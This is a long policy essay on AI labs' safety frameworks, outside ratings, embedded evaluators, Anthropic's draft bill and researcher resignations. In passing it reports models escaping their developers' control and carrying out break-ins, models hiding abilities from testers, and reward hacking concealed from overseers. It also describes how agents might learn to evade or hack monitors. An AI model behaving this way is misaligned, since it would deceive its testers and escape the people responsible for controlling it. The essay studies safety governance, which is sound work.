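Anthropic alone decides how long its training delay lasts. A rule written in advance would leave it less room to change its mind once waiting became expensive, so a lab that feared losing control of its models would have reason to adopt such rules early. Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out the risks each company tests for and what the company will do when a model crosses a danger threshold. Most of these frameworks leave the hardest decisions to the company's judgement at the time.

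### How a safety framework works

A typical rule has four parts. Anthropic's rule on biological weapons is an example.

- **Threshold:** a model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree to make a biological weapon.
- **Test:** staff give the model questions and tasks to find out whether it has that ability.
- **Safeguard:** the company adds filters that block dangerous requests, and security that stops thieves from copying the model.
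- **Consequence:** if the safeguard is not ready, the company holds the model back.

Anthropic activated these safeguards in May 2025. When it announced the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the rule had pushed it to develop better filters, but that the tests had been less useful than it hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials gave ambiguous results and took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished.

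Testing for loss of control is even harder. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that an advanced model might hide dangerous abilities from its testers. Some accidents could also be too large or irreversible for the industry to learn from gradually, the way airlines learned from crashes.

### Anthropic's policy and the promise to stop

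Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It later described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment implied that Anthropic would stop if the safeguards were not ready.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote in the policy's first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to cases where any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

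The policy's changelog, printed in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), records other changes that matter for loss of control.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and act alone no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically, only more testing and preparation |
| March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define tests for the next safety level before it builds models at the current one |
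| May 2025 | Security rules no longer have to protect models from sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | The third version drops the implied promise to pause alone |
| April 2026 | Anthropic clarifies that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit |
| July 2026 | The threshold for automated AI research no longer counts as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, however much AI contributes |

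The early rules set specific requirements, and Anthropic did not meet all of them. On its page about the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late and ran others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and extended the testing interval from three months to six.

In the third version, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation. In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, as well as risk reports every three to six months. In the reports, the company explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The goals are not binding, and Anthropic grades itself on them. According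 to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic met one goal about three months early by building an automated system to find ways round its biological weapons filters.

Anthropic's main defence is that one careful company cannot make the world safe. It argues that if it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Kaplan told *Time* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", in an interview quoted by Firstpost. The company also says that it might be unable to meet some of its future requirements alone, and cites a RAND report's conclusion that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Another argument is that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing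 so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, but that people could easily have got the impression that it was binding itself "to the mast".

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he preferred that it drop them openly rather than break them silently. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They suggested that Anthropic could still have promised a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals. Outsiders could have checked this more easily than a general promise to be careful.

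Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. If rivals are close behind and careless, which is the case lab leaders usually worry about, it says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

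The threshold for automated AI research may soon test these rules. One way to cross it is for AI capabilities to advance twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, plausibly because of that help. METR's estimate that the pace of progress inside Anthropic had roughly doubled comes close, but it covered only well-specified tasks and used 2025, when AI was already contributing, as the baseline. If Anthropic crosses the threshold, its plan calls for ambitious security research, monitoring of all its AI development, alignment assessments and an externally reviewed risk report, but not a halt. Just before its share sale in November, the company said it had activated part of the policy, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

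### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two leading labs have also made their commitments depend on what rivals do. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) quotes a reviewer who found that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. Reviewers saw a risk of a race to the bottom, since each company's standards could fall whenever another's did.

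Google DeepMind's framework now covers misaligned models and models used only inside the company. Internal use can lead to loss of control because a model can escape before its release, as happened at OpenAI in July. OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of its models "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute credits OpenAI with wider risk assessment overall, but urges it to evaluate internal risks before its staff use a model widely.

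OpenAI and Google DeepMind both leave it unclear whether anyone could overrule the chief executive. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the agreement of the company's executives.

OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, probably because of a rule that described specific attacks testers could look for. Stelling and colleagues found that, for loss of control, most companies listed open research questions where one would expect safeguards.

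### Scoring the documents

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria, drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to assess how each company identifies, analyses and treats risks and decides who is responsible for them. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company could have scored 54% by matching the best score on each criterion.

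Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity, and phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing. At least half scored zero for having an executive responsible for risk, while Anthropic scored 75%.

These scores rate companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company could score well by promising things it never did, and a short framework would score badly even if the company was careful. The criteria also measure whether a commitment is present more than how good it is. Anthropic's 34% is for its policy before the February 2026 rewrite, so it includes credit for promises the company has since changed.

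### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six domains. They used public records and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Sneha Revanur, who runs the campaign group Encode. Reviewers graded only the domains they knew and could weight the indicators within each domain as they liked. The institute averaged their grades.

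| Company | Overall score (A+ = 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Current harms | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | C | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | F | D- | D+ |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | F | F |

The industry was weakest in existential safety, the domain most closely related to loss of control. This domain covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, internal monitoring, safety research and support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

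Some of the reviewers' objections apply to the labs' research as well as their rules. One reviewer argued that studying a model's inner workings is not enough because "detection is not prevention". Another thought that alignment would not prevent many current harms, because a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions pleases the user too well.

The companies' rankings do not closely match their owners' statements about slowing AI development. Musk signed the 2023 pause letter and endorsed Amodei's call for pacing, but xAI fell from fourth place to seventh with a failing grade. The institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Reviewers also criticised the company over reports that its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexual images of real people, including minors. Meta, run by Zuckerberg, who rejects a coordinated slowdown, rose from sixth place to fourth. It had tested its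 models more thoroughly and added provisions on loss of control to its framework.

xAI is enough to show that an owner's warnings do not guarantee a careful company. It does not show that warnings are useless as evidence, since Anthropic, whose chief executive has warned at length, came first. Nine companies are too few to establish a pattern in either direction. The evidence also ended on 3 June 2026, before the break-ins, the pauses and the September statements, so the index says nothing about whether Musk's endorsement changed anything at xAI.

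Meta and xAI both got an F for existential safety, the domain of the index most relevant to superintelligence. Meta's lead in the overall score comes from the other five domains.

The index's scores also depend partly on the statements that one might want to compare them with. Its indicators include whether a company's leaders acknowledge catastrophic risks, whether the company endorsed the institute's own call to ban superintelligence, and whether it answered the institute's survey. For the first time, xAI did not answer. These items carry little weight among the 37 indicators, but they raise the scores of companies that make such statements and cooperate with a group that campaigns on the issue.

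The two studies confirm each other less than their similar rankings suggest. The institute took its criteria for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own panel did the grading. Both studies also had to rely heavily on what companies chose to disclose.

### Embedded evaluators

The embedded evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised in September 2026 could check some of what the raters had to take on trust. Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 15 October. Six people from the nonprofit METR received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what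 METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

METR is the only group with this access. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, look at one narrow subject and need the company's permission to publish. Those on the middle tier see more and can publish without permission.

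The terms were hard to agree on. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they worried about exposing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The labs also choose their own evaluators, so evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient.

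In Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who replies that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Krell points out that large banks have whole teams of examiners, and that six people reading every internal document would have little time left for tests of their own. METR also lacks the legal powers of a bank regulator and has to rely on publicity.

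OpenAI named its first four embedded groups in November. Six companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, have also signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to the UA.News article *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Mowshowitz complains that evaluators do not see everything an employee can see, and Anthropic's published terms confirm this. The most serious gap is probably secrecy about architecture, since a new design could let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Still, the access has already given outsiders new information, including METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If evaluators also check Anthropic's figures for safety compute, as the company plans, they will be the first outsiders able to say whether its stated priorities match how it uses its chips.

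### State law and a leaked bill

Labs' lobbying is further evidence of how much restraint they want, because a law can bind companies that would not limit themselves voluntarily. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025. The bill required large developers to publish safety policies, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* quotes the company's view that federal rules would be better but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Amodei later said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed.

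The Future of Life Institute was more critical of other labs. It found that public statements by leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI differed from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

Stelling and colleagues note that under SB 53, California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines make specific promises more binding, but also give lawyers a reason to keep promises vague. Anthropic now has both a Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework written to meet its legal obligations.

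In June 2025 Amodei opposed a Republican proposal to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" in an article covered by CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. A year later he asked Congress to require tests for loss of control and three other dangers, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that the accompanying proposal, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, would accept federal law overriding state law only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

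Anthropic then turned that framework into a draft bill and gave it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the details in the autumn of 2026. As Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains, the largest developers would have to test their models, report serious incidents and submit to regular review by registered outside evaluators. The government could block a model only under strict conditions:

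- The model would have to threaten foreseeable harm in the near future, either damage above $1 billion or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.
- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.
- Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge.

The bill explicitly mentions loss of control, but its legal standard would be hard to apply. Anthropic said it rewrote its own policy partly because tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Before anyone lost control, a government lawyer would have to prove something similar in court and show that the harm was near.

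The bill would also have overridden some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) linked the bill to Anthropic's growing political effort, noting that the company had spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

Supporters of AI safety laws disagreed about how bad the draft was. Mowshowitz collects their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Ketan Ramakrishnan called it "astonishingly bad". Charlie Bullock thought the bill was reasonable, that Anthropic deserved some credit for it, and that it handled auditors' access to information better than a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act. But the bill gave the government weaker powers to write rules and order emergency shutdowns. Bullock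 added that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit those powers, because a president could use them against a company he disliked.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered that the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that some members of Congress would not pass a safety law unless it also limited regulation. He promised to clarify the states' role, including their power to regulate whether a lab can shut down a model. Mowshowitz, who reprints the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that a company that opens with a compromise shows it would accept that compromise.

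### Calvin's list and Amodei's answer

After the leak, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year and asked what kind of company it was. Mowshowitz reprints the list and summarises Amodei's answers.

| Calvin's complaints | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Its own chip design team; $500 billion in compute deals; heavy spending on faster AI research; Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks | This is ordinary business and predates the call for pacing |
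| The third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy; the weaker compliance framework, which has no binding rules on internal use | The company needs the flexibility |
| A letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed Claude's break-ins on a misconfiguration; a remark that "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better |

Amodei replied with his own list, which he thought far outweighed Calvin's. It included the biological filters, the decision to hold back Mythos, Anthropic's support for SB 53, and his call in June for government power to block models, for which he said critics had attacked the company intensely. He also cited Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies controlled from China, its support for limits on chip exports, and its February clash with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, in which it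 gave up a contract.

Several of these actions were expensive, which is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for its principles. But most concern misuse, war or competition with China. Only its support for regulation relates directly to loss of control, and the draft bill complicates that part of the record.

Calvin's first four complaints are the most relevant to the question of resources, and Amodei did not deny any of them. Amodei's defence is that rivals copy Anthropic's responsible practices, which he calls the "race to the top", and that this works much better if Anthropic is at the frontier. If he is right, a lab that feared losing control might still spend most of its compute on more capable models. A lab without that fear would do the same, so Calvin's list cannot show which kind Anthropic is. It does show how much of the strategy outsiders have to take on trust, especially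 now that the company has dropped its promise to stop.

### The five principles

In November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. Companies assess the risks when they start to train a new frontier model and when they start to use it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government bodies or approved outsiders test and audit models, and the authorities can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
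3. Independent evaluators work inside the labs with access close to an employee's.
4. Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and regulators can extend the wait.
5. The more capable a model is, the stricter the safety standards it has to meet, and regulators can stop the training or use of one that falls short.

The proposal would give the government more power than the draft bill would have done.

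| Question | Draft bill | November principles |
|---|---|---|
| When could the government step in? | A near-term risk above a fixed number of casualties or dollars | An unacceptable risk, or safety standards too low for the model's abilities |
| What could it stop? | Release or use | Release, internal use and training |
| What happens to state law? | Federal law overrides some of it | States can go further in most areas |

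Amodei now wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" for state law. Companies that obeyed it would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both points but doubted that the risk assessments would have much effect. He argued that a company that only wanted to satisfy the law could easily write one, and that Anthropic had already shown with its two frameworks that a lab can keep one document for regulators and another for itself.

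Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control, replied that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei still opposes even a pause, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He did not say what evidence would persuade him.

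The principles would constrain Anthropic more than an essay does, because a regulator could use them to stop its training runs. They would constrain its competitors equally, which makes them easier for a worried lab to accept than pausing alone. They would be just as attractive to a lab that wants rules its smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Anthropic has not yet turned them into a bill. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 and hopes to start its postponed pretraining run that month.

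## Researchers who changed their work, resigned or testified

Since 2023, several prominent researchers who fear losing control of AI have changed subject or resigned. They could do so without anybody's agreement, whereas a lab with the same fear may wait for a law or for its rivals before it slows down. The move can mean giving up a salary, shares or years of expertise, so it is usually better evidence of what researchers believe than an interview. It is weaker evidence of how their former employers use their compute.

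### New work after a warning

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI models, left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. He said Google had acted very responsibly, so his departure is not evidence that the company neglected safety. He was 75 and took up public campaigning instead of a new research programme. Business Today reports that he puts the risk of AI causing human extinction at 10% to 20%. In October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). His conduct is consistent with his warnings, but a famous scientist near retirement gives up less by leaving a lab than a 30-year-old researcher does.

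Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, switched his research to making AI safe. In an interview for CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he recalls previously dividing his time between making AI more intelligent and applying it to fields such as medicine and climate. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, admits that he long played down his colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and that ChatGPT made the warnings impossible to play down. His case is a reason for caution about sincere views in general, since he honestly held one that suited his career.

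In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. Its central idea is "Scientist AI", a system that tries to understand and predict the world but has no goals to pursue in it. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, proposes using such systems as guardrails for AI agents. In outline, a guardrail would work like this:

1. An agent proposes an action, such as running a program on a company's server.
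2. The predictor estimates the probability that the action would cause serious harm.
3. If the estimate is above a fixed limit, the action does not go ahead.

If the limit were 1 in 10,000, for example, the guardrail would stop an action that the predictor gave a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm. The scheme depends on the predictor being honest and on its estimates being accurate for actions that nobody has tried.

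Frontier labs also use AI models to watch their agents. Bengio objects to how the labs train those agents. He compares their approach to rewarding drivers for arriving early and then putting speed detectors along the motorway. The drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there, and clever ones might hack the detectors. He wants a training method that leaves a system with no reason to cheat, even when no one is checking.

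For a while the main practical objection to Scientist AI was that customers want agents and it isn't one. An early result addresses this. In his interview with Rob Wiblin, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, Bengio argues that his newer design lets the predictor act as an agent while staying as safe as before, and that it need not cost more than current designs. Critics doubt the approach would be that reliable in practice, and think it may arrive too late because frontier models are improving quickly and are very expensive to match. Bengio seems to share some of their worry about timing. After the break-in at Hugging Face, he expected trouble sooner, and LawZero moved to shorter-term goals, chiefly to show that another kind of training need not lead to reward hacking, in which a system cheats at its task and tries to hide it.

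Canada and Germany gave LawZero CAN$300 million (US$216 million) in September 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *‘We’re losing control,’ AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urges public to be aware*. That is a large sum for a nonprofit, though Anthropic's safety teams may have used compute worth more than that in the third quarter of 2026. Bengio writes that LawZero plans to secure billions more.

### Safe Superintelligence and Anthropic

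Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In their founding statement, they called safe superintelligence their "sole focus" and promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Hetzner, 2024, *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*). Sutskever said at the time that the company would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. According to TIME, he wanted to stay out of the market and avoid getting "stuck in a competitive rat race".

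In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now placed more importance on releasing AI in stages and well in advance, because people find it hard to imagine a very powerful system until they see one. He also thought that superintelligence might take so long to build that going straight for it would be impractical. This moved him closer to OpenAI's position that releasing models early helps society prepare.

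Safe Superintelligence has published so little research that outsiders cannot compare its programme with the Superalignment team's. Sutskever has described the aim as an AI that cares about sentient life, but that description does not explain how to build one. The company's purpose and the career he left behind suggest that he is sincere about safety, though he is also trying to build the superintelligence he warned about. TIME counted his company as at least the third, after OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders believed they could build superintelligent AI more safely than their competitors. The magazine observed that the race had sped up with each new entrant.

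When Jan Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, he said his team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research, all of which had been part of OpenAI's Superalignment plan. This suggests that he had no quarrel with OpenAI's stated research agenda, only with the support it received. Of the three researchers who started or joined a new programme, only Bengio is clearly pursuing a technical approach that the leading labs are not.

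### Five resignations

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, left in October 2024 after more than six years. The newsletter Obsolete quotes his judgement that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. He said he left partly because of constraints on what he could publish. He also disagreed with Altman about China, preferring cooperation on safety because he thought rivalry would tempt people to cut corners. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry.

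Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in a public letter that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI, and that he hoped to study poetry. Business Today groups his reasons with those of people who left later, though his letter was much broader. He also mentioned constant pressure to set aside what matters most but described no particular decision, so his letter provides little evidence about Anthropic's priorities. Anthropic thanked him and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

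Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 had far more effect. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* reports that he had moved to Anthropic only that year, because of its reputation for safety.

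Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought their safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, but he did not accuse either company of faking it, as Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build this kind of AI. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* summarises his view that many OpenAI staff had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would be careful.

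Neither company immediately answered reporters. Evan Hubinger replied to Coxon the next day and agreed with him. He gave the estimate of extinction risk and said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Few employers concede so much after a hostile resignation. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, so the admission went against its interest and is more credible than a forecast that makes its product look good.

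Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about ten days before Coxon resigned, and published his reasons three days after Coxon's resignation. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He would count it as a win just to hold AI progress at its present pace. He doubts that governments will act while outsiders cannot see what happens inside the labs, where a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He therefore joined METR, the group that later put six people inside Anthropic. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) lists what Benton wants companies to disclose, including near-misses and their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic does not seem to have replied to him in detail,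 but the access it gave METR in October meets part of his request for independent assessment.

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, he objected to iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He argued that failures are inevitable under this approach and get worse as models improve. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his charge that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care.

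OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had a good case that week because it had just shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and ended its September pause. But both the pause and the August restrictions followed a failure or an alarming test result, which is the pattern Robinson was criticising. He is a strong witness on this because he saw many launches from the inside. He knew less directly whether OpenAI gave its alignment researchers enough chips, and his published argument was mainly about culture and speed.

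### Whether to leave or stay

Five days after Robinson's essay, Bengio appealed to the researchers he had trained, and to those who had learned from his work, to leave the frontier labs if they truly prioritized safety. He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. He rejected each company's belief that it must get there first because only it can be trusted. In his view, no company or country is prepared to build such AI safely.

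He conceded that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. An alignment researcher who leaves loses access to the newest models and the compute to study them. Benton describes another reason. His former colleagues feel trapped because they believe that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and that they may take part in something terrible if they continue. In a passage that Bengio quotes, Coxon described a more passive version to *Time*, in which people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own part of it as safe as they can.

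Some people with the same fears have instead joined AI labs. Joe Carlsmith had spent nearly seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy, where he wrote reports on how AI systems might seek power or deceive their trainers. Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was joining the company to help design Claude's character, a job nobody can do from outside. His move shows why taking a job at a frontier lab is poor evidence that someone has stopped worrying.

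The argument for leaving is stronger for some jobs than for others. A lab loses someone who was making its models more capable when a pretraining researcher such as Coxon resigns, but if an alignment researcher resigns, it may train the same model with less safety work. Staff who worry about loss of control also argue internally for caution, and if they all left, decisions about the next training run would fall mostly to the people who worried least. Bengio would reply that such staff make a dangerous project look responsible by staying. That is hard to test, although Amodei has written that responsible practices helped Anthropic recruit.

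A mass resignation would differ from a few individual ones because a lab could not quickly replace several hundred experts. But no researcher can arrange one alone, so each faces a smaller version of the problem a lab faces when it considers slowing down. Bengio also has a stake in the outcome. He ended his appeal by saying that LawZero lacks time, "and people like you".

### What leaders said in private

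Leaders would presumably be calmer in private if their warnings were only marketing. The best records of what they said privately come from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused the company of abandoning its founding mission and made many of the founders' emails public.

In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. A month later he proposed a lab that would create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". He wrote all this more than seven years before ChatGPT, so he was not promoting a product to customers. The blog post and emails also show that he both feared AI and wanted to build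 it first from the beginning.

Even so, Altman had a reason to tell Musk in the emails that he feared AI too, because Musk was already known for that fear and was rich enough to fund a lab. A private message is more credible than a speech only if its reader is harder to fool than the speech's audience, or if the writer has less to gain from persuading that reader.

In another email, sent in January 2016, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, because publishing everything could help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware build something unsafe. He added that sharing the research was still the right strategy for the time being, for recruitment. His fear appears to be real, but the email also shows that OpenAI's public principle of openness could serve hiring.

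In September 2017, OpenAI's founders argued about who would run a for-profit version of the organization. Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that his proposed structure could give him absolute control over AGI, and they also questioned Altman's motives. They were as worried about a human dictator as about a machine that nobody could stop. The concern about concentrated power, which Altman put first for much of 2026, was therefore not new.

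People who testify under oath risk prosecution if they lie. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo to OpenAI's independent directors before they fired Altman, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Sutskever voted to remove Altman about a month after saying he was focused on preventing a rogue superintelligence, but the memo was mainly about honesty and management, so the vote does not show that he was acting on that fear. Rosie Campbell's testimony about the AGI Readiness team is more directly relevant to how OpenAI used its resources, because she described the company closing a group whose work she thought it needed.

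Staff have also described private conversations to reporters and on social media. OpenAI and Anthropic employees told Reuters that they were increasingly uneasy about the next generation of models and less confident that their companies could oversee them, according to the Cyprus Mail. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers use sensible phrasing with the press but express fear in private. Benton says that many of his former colleagues are terrified, and that Hubinger worked on these problems for years before there was money in them. If these accounts are accurate, leaders have understated their fears in public, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings are hype.

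### Whose accounts reach the public

Almost all of this evidence comes from people with a reason to speak, and few of them are typical. Researchers who are satisfied with their company's safety work seldom write essays about it when they leave. The number of public resignations is therefore a poor guide to opinion inside a lab. In a lab with 1,000 staff, outsiders would see about five public resignations if 100 people thought the lab neglected safety and each had a 5% chance of resigning publicly. The number would be the same if 500 people thought so and each had a 1% chance.

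Employees who are worried enough to sign something still seem unlikely to resign. Hundreds of Anthropic employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but only Coxon and Benton have since become widely known for leaving over safety.

Money gives researchers one reason to stay silent. Anthropic's share sale in November made many of its employees millionaires and some billionaires, as CBS News pointed out to Bengio. Someone with that much at stake may keep quiet, or may come to believe, as Bengio once did, that the work is safer than it is. Coxon had joined Anthropic only that year, so he probably had fewer shares to lose than longer-serving colleagues. Confidentiality rules also discourage people from speaking. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. Whether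 or not the dismissals were justified, they may have made colleagues more wary of talking to reporters.

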